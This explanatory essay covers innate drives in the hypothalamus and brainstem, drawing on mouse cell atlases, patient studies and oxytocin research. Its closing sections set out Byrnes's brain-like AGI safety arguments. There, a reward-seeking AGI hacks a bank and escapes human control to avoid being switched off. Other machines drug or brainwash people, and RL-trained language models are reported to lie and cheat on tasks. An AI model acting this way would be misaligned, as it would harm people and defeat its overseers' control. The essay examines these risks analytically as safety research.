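Thirst is one of the best-understood drives. When an animal loses water, its blood becomes saltier. Neurons in two tiny structures in and beside the front of the hypothalamus detect this and fire faster. They excite other neurons. Some of these release vasopressin, and others make the animal search for water and find drinking rewarding. As the animal drinks, signals from its mouth and throat quiet the thirst neurons within about a minute, well before the water has diluted its blood.

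When researchers use light to switch on the thirst neurons of a mouse that has just drunk its fill, it starts drinking again within seconds. Switching on a neighboring group of neurons makes a thirsty mouse stop drinking. The desire for water is innate, although a mouse has to learn where its water bottle is.

Stimulating one small group of cells in the hypothalamus makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Stimulating another makes a male attack whatever is in front of him, even an inflated glove. A third group supports parenting. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but they groom them instead when researchers stimulate these cells.

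Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, list rodent experiments in which particular cells produced thirst, breathlessness, itching, nausea or something like loneliness. The cells that produced the loneliness-like state are dopamine neurons in the upper brainstem. After a mouse has spent a day alone, meeting another mouse activates them strongly. When researchers stimulated these neurons, mice spent more time near other mice but avoided the place where they had been stimulated, as though the stimulation felt unpleasant. Silencing the neurons reduced the usual increase in sociability after isolation. Activity in these cells seems to work somewhat like hunger, making isolation unpleasant so that the animal seeks company.

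### The cell atlases

Recent atlases of the whole mouse brain show that the greatest variety of neurons is in the brainstem, hypothalamus and other deep structures. To make the atlases, researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouped the cells with similar patterns, which gave thousands of types. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. Biologists had long expected the cortex to have the most types, and one estimated that it might contain 1,000.

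Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^k

They report that k is below 1 in the areas that repeat the same types and above 1 in the deep structures. The exponents in the table are invented to illustrate this.

| k | Increase in neurons | Increase in cell types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 8 times |

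Chen and Macosko's explanation builds on Byrnes's two subsystems. A general-purpose learning system can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, because what it learns depends on its input, but innate reactions need their own wiring. To swallow without choking, for example, an animal has to move dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing. Chen and Macosko argue that a separate circuit had to evolve for each such problem, and that the drives work the same way.

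The cell counts are good evidence because several research groups produced the atlases independently. The interpretation is less independent, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. One would expect a great variety of cells if these regions contain many innate circuits, but the variety doesn't show what the circuits do. Many of them may control breathing, digestion and blood pressure. Chen and Macosko also count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives in these regions, but they don't identify any cells responsible for compassion.

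They also place the pallidum in the Steering Subsystem. This would help explain why, in experiments Habib cites, animals needed the lower pallidum to show normal pleasure at a sweet taste.

The atlases also help explain why human injuries reveal so little. If a drive depends on only a few thousand cells, a person could lose 30 percent of them, enough to cause symptoms, and the usual methods of counting neurons would miss the loss. Different groups of cells lie so close together that a tumor or a surgeon's instrument will damage many groups at once.

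### People who cannot feel thirst or fullness

People can completely lose the drive to drink. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* (Atila, Refardt and Christ-Crain, 2025) explains that most patients who lack vasopressin pass a great deal of urine but stay healthy because they feel thirsty and drink. In rare cases, usually after extensive surgery for a tumor above the pituitary, the damage also includes the cells that detect salty blood, and patients stop feeling thirsty. Many of them have to drink a fixed amount each day, and their high risk of illness and death suggests that knowing they need water doesn't fully replace thirst.

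Hypothalamic damage more often increases hunger than reduces it. Craniopharyngiomas, benign tumors that grow near the pituitary, often press on the hypothalamus or invade it. Both the tumor and the operation to remove it can destroy hypothalamic tissue. More than half of people treated for tumors in this area become obese, according to Leibnitz, Christ-Crain and Atila (2025), in *Oxytocin*. Damage to the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus can make a person excessively hungry and reduce the energy they burn, so they can gain weight even on a modest diet.

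Hypothalamic damage usually impairs appetite control more than intelligence. Most patients' IQs remain in the normal range after treatment for a craniopharyngioma, although many have trouble with memory and attention. A patient can therefore know they have just eaten and still feel hungry.

### Social life after a craniopharyngioma

Many of these patients also have social problems. *Oxytocin in response to MDMA provocation test* (Atila, Holze and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of craniopharyngioma that found personality changes in 31 percent of patients and psychological or social problems, including anxiety, depression and withdrawal, in 47 percent. It also describes a six-year-old who, according to the parents, became more isolated and less interested in physical contact with the family after pituitary surgery. After treatment with a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that the hypothalamus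 produces, the child began playing with relatives again and got on better with other children.

The child's story suggests a loss of social motivation rather than skill, because touching one's parents takes little skill. But it is a single case with no placebo. A child recovering from brain surgery may become more sociable without the treatment, and parents who know about the treatment may look harder for signs of improvement.

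*Hypothalamic obesity in pediatric vs. adult craniopharyngioma* (2026) summarizes a study that found milder problems in 29 survivors of a childhood tumor, assessed about seven years later on average. Their psychological and social quality of life was average, though they had some trouble with attention, mood and other people. Those whose tumors lay behind the crossing of the optic nerves, nearer the hypothalamus, tended to do worse, as did those who had needed more surgery. Quality of life was better in those whose operation was longer ago.

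*Prevalence of Neurobehavioral, Social, and Emotional Dysfunction* reports that children treated for a craniopharyngioma have more behavioral and social problems than those treated for other benign brain tumors. Both groups have lived through a brain tumor and the fear that it will return, so the difference suggests that the tumor's location matters, but damage to the hypothalamus may not be the reason. The tumor can also damage the optic nerves, and a child who sees poorly will miss facial expressions. Radiotherapy can impair thinking, fluid build-up can damage the rest of the brain, and classmates may exclude an obese child.

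The surgery can also injure frontal tissue. Scheffer and colleagues note that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex alone can make it hard to recognize emotion in voices and faces. Researchers would need patients with purely hypothalamic damage, normal sight and fully treated hormone deficiencies to rule out these explanations, and few such patients exist.

### Laughing fits, rage and antisocial behavior

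A hypothalamic hamartoma is a lump of malformed tissue, present from birth, that contains neurons and can cause seizures. During a seizure, the person may laugh for no reason, usually without feeling amused. Electrodes have recorded seizures starting inside the lump, and stimulating it can set off the laughter. The hamartoma must activate the circuits that produce the laughter, but those circuits could extend well beyond the hypothalamus. The lack of amusement suggests that the brain can produce a social signal without the feeling that normally goes with it.

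Some children with hamartomas also have violent rages, which often improve after surgeons remove or disconnect the tissue. This improvement is evidence that the hamartoma contributed to the rages. But surgery may help mainly by stopping seizures, because uncontrolled epilepsy can make a child irritable and impair intelligence.

Destroying part of the hypothalamus may also make people aggressive. In 1969, the neurologists Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman with a tumor in her ventromedial hypothalamus who overate, flew into rages and developed dementia. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite later reports of antisocial behavior after damage to the same region or to the upper brainstem. They add that most antisocial changes after injuries outside the ventromedial prefrontal cortex came with more basic symptoms, such as sleepiness and overeating. Constant hunger might lead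 a patient to steal food or attack someone who withholds it, even if the patient cares about other people as much as before.

This also makes it hard to compare people with mice. Stimulating cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus makes mice attack, but in these patients the region was damaged. The damage may have removed cells that normally restrain aggression, or irritated surviving cells that promote it.

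Chen and Macosko cite human cases in which electrically stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or déjà vu. Shame is a social emotion, so these cases suggest that activity in or near the hypothalamus can produce social feelings as well as hunger and thirst. But the current can spread to nearby fibers, and producing a feeling by stimulating a region doesn't prove that the region is necessary for it. They also list extreme generosity, citing a paper on Parkinson's disease and dopamine. This is weaker evidence about any particular cells because dopamine acts in many parts of the brain.

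### Prader-Willi syndrome

Prader-Willi syndrome occurs when a child lacks working copies of certain genes on chromosome 15 that normally come from the father. Affected babies are floppy and feed poorly, but in childhood most develop an insatiable hunger, and families may have to lock up food. Many people with the syndrome also have temper outbursts and difficulty with friendships, and most have mild or moderate intellectual disability.

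Doctors attribute the hunger mainly to the hypothalamus, but the missing genes affect cells throughout the brain and body, so the syndrome is weak evidence about the hypothalamus's role in social behavior. *Neuropeptides and the Autonomic Nervous System in Prader–Willi Syndrome* (2025) describes mice that lack one of these genes, *Magel2*. They have less vasopressin than normal mice in the lateral septum, a region deep in the forebrain, and restoring vasopressin signaling there made their social behavior more normal. The evidence in people is inconsistent. One study found a normal number of vasopressin neurons in the hypothalamus, while others found lower than normal vasopressin levels in the blood or spinal fluid.

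Trials of oxytocin spray in people with the syndrome have had mixed effects on hunger, anxiety and social behavior, according to Paparella, Bei and colleagues (2025) in *Oxytocin Deficiency in Childhood and Adolescence*. If a lack of oxytocin were the main cause of their social difficulties, the spray would probably have clearer benefits, unless it is given too late or too little of it reaches the brain.

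### Testing for missing oxytocin

The hypothalamus makes oxytocin and vasopressin in neighboring cells, so damage that destroys the cells making one may also destroy those making the other. In animals, oxytocin promotes maternal care and bonding. If it does the same in people, patients who lack vasopressin might also have lost some of their social motivation.

Daughters, Manstead and Rees (2017) tested this idea in *Hypopituitarism is associated with lower oxytocin concentrations and reduced empathic ability*. They compared 20 patients who lacked vasopressin, 15 who lacked other pituitary hormones but not vasopressin, and 20 healthy people. In one test, participants chose the word that best described the feeling in a photograph of someone's eyes. Both patient groups did worse than the healthy group. Group membership accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in scores after adjustment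 for age and sex, which is a large effect.

However, the patients who lacked vasopressin did no worse than the other patients. If damage to the oxytocin cells were the cause, the patients without vasopressin should have done worse, because theirs were at greater risk. The three groups' saliva oxytocin levels did not differ reliably (p = 0.086). A difference appeared only when the researchers combined the two patient groups and removed an outlier (p = 0.031). In a second test, on recognizing facial expressions, oxytocin levels did not explain the patients' lower scores.

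Both tests measured skill, while a questionnaire about empathy came closer to measuring motivation. On the questionnaire, both patient groups rated themselves about 2.2 on average, compared with 2.5 for healthy people. But the patients described their relationships with their parents much as healthy people did, so they showed no sign of having become less attached to them.

A single measurement of oxytocin is unreliable, because the body releases the hormone in pulses and breaks it down quickly. *The oxytocin system in patients with craniopharyngioma* (2025) finds no reliable difference in baseline saliva levels between patients and healthy people, while *Quality of life, morbidity, mortality, and long-term prognosis after craniopharyngioma* (2026) reports lower levels in patients. A better test is to stimulate the hypothalamus to release oxytocin and measure the rise.

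In a 2023 study, Atila and colleagues did this with MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel close to others and releases a lot of oxytocin. They compared 15 patients who lacked vasopressin with 15 healthy people of the same sex and similar age and weight. Everyone took 100 milligrams of MDMA in one session and a placebo in another, without knowing which was which. The table gives median values.

| Measure | Healthy people | Patients |
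|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin in the blood before MDMA | 77 pg/mL | 60 pg/mL |
| Largest rise in oxytocin after MDMA | 659 pg/mL | 66 pg/mL |
| Anxiety just before MDMA (scale of 20 to 80) | 30 | 31 |
| Anxiety three hours after MDMA | 24 | 30 |
| Usual level of anxiety in daily life (scale of 20 to 80) | 28 | 41 |
| Trouble identifying and describing feelings (scale of 20 to 100) | 30 | 47 |

The difference in oxytocin is too large to be chance and is strong evidence that these patients could not release the hormone normally. In eight of the 15, only the back of the pituitary, which releases vasopressin and oxytocin, had stopped working, so a lack of other pituitary hormones can't be the whole explanation. MDMA also made healthy people more trusting, open and talkative, but had much less of this effect on the patients. In an empathy test, it strengthened healthy people's emotional responses to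 positive pictures but weakened the patients'.

It is less certain that missing oxytocin caused the difference in feelings. The patients also felt less high and less stimulated and had fewer bad effects, so their psychological response was weaker overall, not just in its social part. Their heart rate and blood pressure rose about as much as healthy people's, so the drug did reach them. They also lacked vasopressin, which affects social behavior in animals. Desmopressin doesn't solve this problem, because it acts mainly on the receptor type through which vasopressin affects the kidneys.

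MDMA may also increase empathy through something other than oxytocin. Kuypers, de la Torre and colleagues (2014) gave it to 20 healthy people who had used it before, and found that the change in their empathy was unrelated to the oxytocin in their blood. This is not decisive, because blood levels may not reflect what happens in the brain. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (2025) concludes that the drug increases people's emotional response to others but not their ability to work out what others feel, and that oxytocin's role in this is complex.

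Doctors still have no validated test for oxytocin deficiency. The 2025 review by Atila and colleagues describes a promising alternative: measuring neurophysin I, a protein released with oxytocin that lasts longer in the blood. After MDMA, it rose about 20-fold in healthy people and hardly at all in patients who lack vasopressin. But some people who lack vasopressin may still make oxytocin. About half of the women with pituitary disease in published case series could breastfeed, whereas mice without any oxytocin can't release milk.

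Giving patients the hormone would test more directly whether they need it. *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)* (Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which patients use an oxytocin or placebo spray twice a day for 28 days. The treatment will count as successful for a patient whose anxiety score falls by at least 5 points or whose emotion-recognition score rises by at least 4 points out of 42. A patient could meet either target without wanting more company. The researchers will also ask someone close to each patient about changes in the patient's emotional and social behavior, and these reports may be more informative.

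### Which drives depend on these structures

The evidence is much stronger for bodily drives than for social ones.

| Drive | Evidence from animals | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Stimulating particular cells starts or stops drinking | Strong: some patients lose thirst after hypothalamic damage |
| Hunger | Stimulating particular cells causes overeating | Strong: hypothalamic damage often causes excessive hunger |
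| Aggression | Stimulating particular cells causes attacks | Suggestive: rages in some people with hamartomas or tumors |
| Seeking company | Silencing brainstem cells reduces sociability after isolation | Weak: some patients withdraw, for reasons that may not involve the hypothalamus |
| Parenting | Stimulating particular cells makes males groom pups | None from hypothalamic or brainstem damage |
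| Concern for others' welfare | No specific cells identified | Weak: lower self-rated empathy and a weaker response to MDMA |

No study of brain damage has shown that a person needs a particular part of the hypothalamus or brainstem to want company or care about others. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes nevertheless places the main circuits for social behavior in the hypothalamus and a neighboring region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. This is a reasonable inference from animals, because the hypothalamus is ancient and does similar work in mice and people. But human social life could depend on circuits that mice lack, or on the same circuits in a different way.

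In 2025, researchers studying obesity compared human and mouse hypothalamus cells. Byrnes suggests that the same method could show whether people have counterparts of the cells that control parenting, aggression or loneliness in mice. Finding them would make the animal experiments a better guide to people, but would not show that the human cells do the same job.

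## What a brain-like AGI could leave out

A computer doesn't need to breathe, sweat or digest food, so an engineer copying the human brain could leave out much of what the hypothalamus and brainstem do. Byrnes studies the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and decides by the same principles as the human brain. He argues that the engineer could also leave out the drives behind compassion and guilt and still build a machine as intelligent as any person. He expects builders to omit those drives unless someone first works out how to include them.

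### Three categories of drives

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories in *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026). Category A contains whatever a system needs to become intelligent, and his main candidate is curiosity. Programs that learned by trial and error did badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, until researchers gave them an incentive to explore. But a system that was only curious might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, so it may also need an innate pull toward people, speech and technology. Newborns seem to have a similar pull toward faces and voices.

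Byrnes thinks these drives matter most early in training. A mature system trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information anyway, because it would have learned from experience that this helps. He admits he doesn't know everything that belongs in the category.

Category B contains every other innate human drive, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, and the social instincts that he thinks underlie love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. Category C contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

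Byrnes uses these categories to predict what builders will do. Because they want capable systems, they will copy the brain's learning algorithms and add curiosity and anything else in category A. They will leave out compassion and guilt, because a system can become intelligent without them and nobody knows how they work. They will still have to reward the system for something, and an invented drive, such as one to raise a bank balance, is easy to program. This will work well at first, but once the system is competent enough, it will find unintended ways to raise the balance, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. Byrnes also expects such a system to try to escape human control, because people might stop it from raising the balance by switching it off.

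The brain cases can test only this argument's claim that intelligence doesn't require compassion. They can't show what programmers will choose. A company might want to build a considerate machine because customers would prefer one, but Byrnes replies that wanting to build one isn't enough if nobody knows what code to write.

### How strong the human evidence is

Byrnes supports his claim by citing people whose social drives seem unusual but who clearly have general intelligence. He lists high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and S.M., the woman with almost no amygdala.

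No sociopath lacks the whole of category B. Byrnes suggests in a footnote that everyone has much the same circuits but the strength of each drive varies, sometimes so much that a drive is "effectively absent." He also notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, so they must have some social drives. His evidence therefore comes from people with weak compassion, and he has to extrapolate to a machine with none.

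Some of Byrnes's examples are also weaker than others. He writes that S.M. "more-or-less lacks negative social emotions," but she can still feel anger, and nobody compared her low ratings of guilt and shame with healthy people's. People with schizophrenia say they still want connection. Byrnes suggests elsewhere that many autistic people have fairly typical compassion but care less about being admired. If so, they show that a person can be intelligent without much desire for admiration, not without compassion.

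Psychopathy supports his claim better than E.V.R.'s case does. Its signs often appear early in childhood, so many people with psychopathy became intelligent while already caring little about others, whereas E.V.R. changed only as an adult. If intelligence depended heavily on compassion, people with very little compassion should be noticeably less intelligent, and they don't seem to be. Still, a small amount of compassion might be enough for a child's intelligence to develop.

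### Which components an engineer could omit

The table shows separately whether a person can lack each structure and whether an AGI could do without the computation that structure performs. Its third column is partly guesswork, since nobody has built a brain-like AGI.

| Structure | Can a person lack it? | Could an AGI omit its computation? | Does concern for others depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
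| Cerebellum | Yes, usually with delays and clumsiness | Perhaps, if its signals travel fast enough | Probably not, though few cases bear on this |
| One cerebral hemisphere | Yes, sometimes with an average IQ | No, because the other hemisphere still performs it | Not on either one alone |
| Corpus callosum | Yes, often with a normal IQ | Only if the system isn't split into two halves | Probably not, though social skill suffers |
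| Hippocampus | Nobody well studied has lost all of it | No, if the AGI must remember single events | Apparently not |
| Amygdala | Almost all of it | Not entirely, because an AGI must learn what to avoid | Partly: some concern survives its loss |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Much of it, often with a normal IQ | No, because an AGI must compare options | Yes, to a considerable extent |
| Basal ganglia and medial frontal cortex | Parts of them, with a loss of initiative | No, if the AGI must act without prompting | Acting on it does |
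| Insula | Yes, in at least one case | Perhaps, if the AGI has no body to monitor | Unclear |
| Nearly all of the cortex | Yes, but without general intelligence | No | Unknown, though a desire for company can survive |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | No | Most of it, but not the drives in category A | Probably, mainly on evidence from animals |

The hippocampus shows why the second and third columns can differ. Jon became knowledgeable with badly damaged hippocampi, but a machine with his memory for events couldn't run a project without constant reminders. Engineers have already borrowed from this structure. Asterisk describes the AI company DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games in 2013 as partly a digital echo of how the hippocampus replays experiences.

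The cerebellum is the best candidate to leave out. If its job is to compensate for slow feedback from the body, an AGI whose signals travel much faster than nerve impulses may need it less. But a robot would still have to wait for its motors and limbs to move, so it might need something similar.

Most of the computations an AGI would need are for learning, remembering, comparing and acting. None of these obviously requires the machine to care about anyone. Even the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which people seem to need to feel normal concern for others, could in principle compare the value of two investments without considering another person's welfare.

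### A possible circuit for compassion

If compassion isn't part of intelligence, someone would have to design it into a brain-like AGI. In a 2024 essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes sketched how the brain might produce compassion, and published a revised preprint in May 2026.

The hypothalamus has no access to learned concepts such as "friend," and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

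Byrnes's solution starts with simple detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person." A circuit then learns which thoughts usually accompany this signal, so the signal can later come on when someone only remembers or imagines a friend.

Another circuit learns which patterns in the cortex accompany a person's own pleasure or displeasure. When Anna burns her hand, for example, the circuit learns that the pattern representing pain goes with real displeasure. Later, Anna sees her friend Ben burn his hand. The "person" signal comes on, and for a fraction of a second her brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings. The pattern for pain still becomes active because Ben looks hurt, and the circuit responds with "displeasure". Since the "person" signal is also on, the hypothalamus can treat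 this displeasure as Ben's.

The circuit also has to stop learning at that moment. Otherwise it would learn that the pattern for pain sometimes occurs when Anna herself is fine, and it would gradually stop responding to Ben.

Whether Ben's pain then feels bad to Anna depends on whether her brain classes him as a friend or an enemy and on how important he seems. Byrnes describes this in words and diagrams, but it amounts to a multiplication:

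reward = person signal × friendship × importance × apparent feeling

The person signal is 0 or 1. Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, importance runs from 0 to 1, and apparent feeling runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. The numbers below are invented.

| What Anna encounters | Person signal | Friendship | Importance | Apparent feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
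| A close friend in pain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| An enemy in pain | 1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.36 |
| A stranger in pain | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| A friend in pain, whom she avoids thinking about | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |

Byrnes guesses that the person signal and the friendship setting are in the hypothalamus, and that importance depends on the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem that controls alertness. He places the circuit that reads other people's feelings in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. That location fits the handle experiment, since patients with ventromedial damage might keep the drive to help a stranger but lack the signal that triggers it. But researchers had linked this region to social behavior long before Byrnes guessed, so the match is not a successful prediction.

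Byrnes is confident about the detectors and learning circuits but calls the compassion circuit speculative and at best oversimplified, and nobody has found its neurons. He suggests that experimenters first identify cells in an animal's brainstem that detect other members of its species, then trace where those cells send their signals and test each target in turn. Behavior alone will not show whether the circuit exists. Rats free trapped companions they feel friendly toward, as they would if they had the circuit, but Byrnes points out that they may simply find a happy rat's squeak rewarding.

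### What sympathy reward might do in a machine

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's effects into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
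| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which gives a person a reason to help but also a reason to look away, as in the last row of Anna's table. They can relieve their own discomfort without helping by deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, is doing fine, or is hardly a person. Byrnes thinks this is one source of dehumanization. He suspects that people often help anyway partly because they like to be seen as compassionate, which is an effect of approval reward.

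*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes giving an AGI some form of sympathy and approval reward and omitting the two social drives directed at enemies. Even this could go badly wrong. A very powerful machine with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they had chosen it. Approval reward could restrain it by making it take pride in following norms and respecting people's wishes. But a machine that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

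Byrnes is also unsure whether approval reward would keep working without a balance of power, and he argues both sides. People who are tempted to lie often imagine being caught, but a machine far cleverer than everyone else might never need to worry about that. One reason for optimism is that people can care how they would look to Jesus or even a cartoon character, even though neither will catch them in a lie.

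The detectors could also cause problems. In people, they make it easy to feel sorry for a teddy bear and hard to feel sorry for bacteria. A machine that encountered most people as text might never recognize them as people unless its designers gave it different detectors. Byrnes warns against simply copying human instincts, because they evolved in creatures that have human bodies and grow up slowly in human cultures.

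### Hawkins and the cortex without goals

Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the cortex, also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that supplies drives, but he concludes that a machine based on the cortex would be safe. According to *Two subsystems*, Hawkins argues that the cortex builds a model of the world and has no goals of its own, so a copy of it would be as harmless as a map on a table. He attributes greed and the desire to survive to the older part, which he doesn't intend to copy.

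Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A machine needs a goal to do anything useful, and its safety depends on what that goal is. Hawkins says little about how engineers should choose the goal.

Patients such as KD, who reason well but mostly when prompted, come closest to what Hawkins describes. They pose no threat, but a machine like them would be much less useful than one with goals, so a competitor would have good reason to build one with goals.

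One commenter on Byrnes's essay partly defends Hawkins, suggesting that perhaps engineers should build something close to a cortex alone and direct it with written requests. This would avoid giving the machine lasting goals of its own, but it would work only if the machine could learn enough without them.

### Damasio and the need for feeling

Damasio's work raises the possibility that Byrnes has made category A too small. E.V.R. kept his high test scores but made ruinous decisions. If Damasio is right that people need feelings to make good decisions, a machine with curiosity and little else might excel at test problems but manage a business so badly that it fails.

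Byrnes could accept most of this. In his account, every desire, including the desire to understand the universe, ultimately comes from reward signals, and a mind without them would do nothing. But he would deny that the signals have to resemble human feelings. A chess program compares moves by estimating how likely each is to win, without any bodily feelings. Chess is far simpler than business, though, and feelings may be a good way to summarize long experience when nobody can calculate the odds.

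The feelings that matter to Damasio's argument are mostly about oneself, such as unease about possibly losing money. A person could need such feelings to plan sensibly without needing compassion, as the sociopaths Byrnes knew seem to show. Damasio's evidence is therefore a good reason to add some way of valuing outcomes to the list of essentials, but not to add concern for others.

### Could a machine learn to care from simple rewards?

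A more hopeful view is that any brain that learns from reward will come to care about others, without needing a special circuit for it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for this in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. "I am eating" and "my friend is eating" have a lot in common, so the brain may represent them in similar ways and could assign some of the value of the first to the second. Millidge thinks evolution often had to reduce this natural empathy, for example toward rivals.

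Byrnes replies that the spillover won't last. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who likes one doesn't keep liking the other after finding that it tastes bad. Under the standard rule for learning from dopamine, a false estimate can fade quickly. Suppose a child values being hugged at 10 and, because of the resemblance, initially values seeing someone else hugged at 6. Watching the hug gives the child no warmth or touch, so the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate halves with each viewing, to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75.

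This is a strong objection to the simplest version of Millidge's idea, but it assumes that the child gets nothing from watching the hug and that the brain keeps correcting its estimate. Byrnes's own compassion circuit depends on switching off this kind of correction at the right moment. So he and Millidge disagree partly about how much special machinery the brain needs, and Byrnes says he would gladly discuss any specific mechanism that preserved the spillover.

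Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, also tries to explain human values without much special machinery. In this theory, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A child who gets sweet juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for cups when juice is nearby. Many such habits of thought, called shards, eventually make up the child's values. These values can then influence what the child does, and so what the child learns. For example, a girl who likes playing with her brother may avoid situations that would make her stop liking him.

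This gives care a way to maintain itself, which Millidge's spillover lacks, but care still needs a starting point. A boy who shares a toy may get a smile in return, but the smile will strengthen his generosity only if he already likes smiles or has learned that they lead to something he likes. If the liking is innate, it belongs in category B. Shard theory's supporters could reply that a few simple innate likings would be much easier to program than Byrnes's circuit.

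The boy might also learn to be kind because kindness benefits him. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that children depend on others so completely that other people's well-being usually predicts their own, and that adults continue to benefit from being nice. The commenter adds that many psychopaths learned their behavior in abusive homes, where kindness brought them nothing. Byrnes doubts that a habit would last once it stopped being useful. For example, he accepted as a child that he must not drive, but he started driving as soon as he was old enough.

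Research on psychopathy supports Byrnes on this point, because it points to genes more than to harsh parenting. The two Iowa patients also grew up in stable homes where kindness was presumably rewarded, yet neither became considerate. This may be because they lost the ability to learn from social feedback, though, not because they lost an innate drive.

### People without compassion grow up among people who have it

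A sociopath can become intelligent with little compassion, but he grows up in a society where most people have more. He learns language from parents who talk to him and science from teachers who want him to understand it. His case therefore doesn't show that a population of sociopaths could have invented language or science.

This matters because Byrnes's standard for AGI is high. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) discusses artificial superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. In it, he points out that humans built their whole civilization without anyone giving them training data. He attributes this to the brain's ability to pursue goals by planning and learning from reward. But the people who built it also trusted one another, taught their children and wanted to be admired for their discoveries. If those motives were necessary, some of category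 B belongs in category A, at least for machines that have to create a civilization from nothing.

A brain-like AGI wouldn't be in that position, because it could read what humans have already written, much as a sociopath can go to university. Machines that needed to cooperate could do so for selfish reasons, or because their builders had given them all the same goal. The objection weakens the claim that compassion contributes nothing to intelligence, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that starts with what others have produced by cooperating.

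### What language models add

Language models such as Claude write complex software and solve difficult mathematics problems without a cerebellum, amygdala or hypothalamus, so a system can be highly capable without copying the brain's parts. They are weaker evidence about which of the brain's computations a system can omit, because training may have produced equivalents of some of those computations.

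Language models also usually behave considerately, although nobody has programmed a compassion circuit into them. In pretraining, they first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them on feedback that favors helpful and polite answers, and later reward them for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as passing a software test.

Byrnes accepts in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's models mostly seem nice, and he doubts that this is a front, but he thinks it reveals little about brain-like AGI. A language model that predicts a kind reply can simply output it, so it picks up the habits of people who had social drives. Human brains don't work this way. Someone who sees Ahmed waiting in line for ice cream learns where to get it, but will join the line only if they want some. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could learn from watching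 people that they are kind to one another without wanting to be kind itself.

He estimates that about 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will correctly prove a hard theorem. The last column converts them into bits, with one bit for each doubling of the probability.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
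|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining on text | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 30% | 5 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95 percent of the gain, but that share understates the importance of the later stages. Raising a model's success rate on the theorem from one in a thousand to almost a third makes a model that was of little use very useful. The later stages may also influence a model's character more than its knowledge, because they select which of the many kinds of behavior in human writing the model displays.

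Byrnes worries about the last stage in particular. A model that is reliably kind and one that is kind only until it sees an advantage in being unkind give the same polite answers, so training on feedback can't distinguish them. Rewarding a model for getting results by any means could then favor the second kind. As evidence, he cites reports that models with more of this training lie and cheat more often than their predecessors. Some of that cheating came from badly designed tasks where cheating was the only or easiest way to pass, and he expects developers to fix those.

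In his February 2026 essay, he argues that if language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans have already worked out, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If developers do take them further, he says, it will be by rewarding results so heavily that the influence of human writing fades. He asks readers to imagine sealing millions of models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make scientific progress, the models would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only the pursuit of results could guide them reliably.

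He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Asterisk points out that if they are right, his account of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

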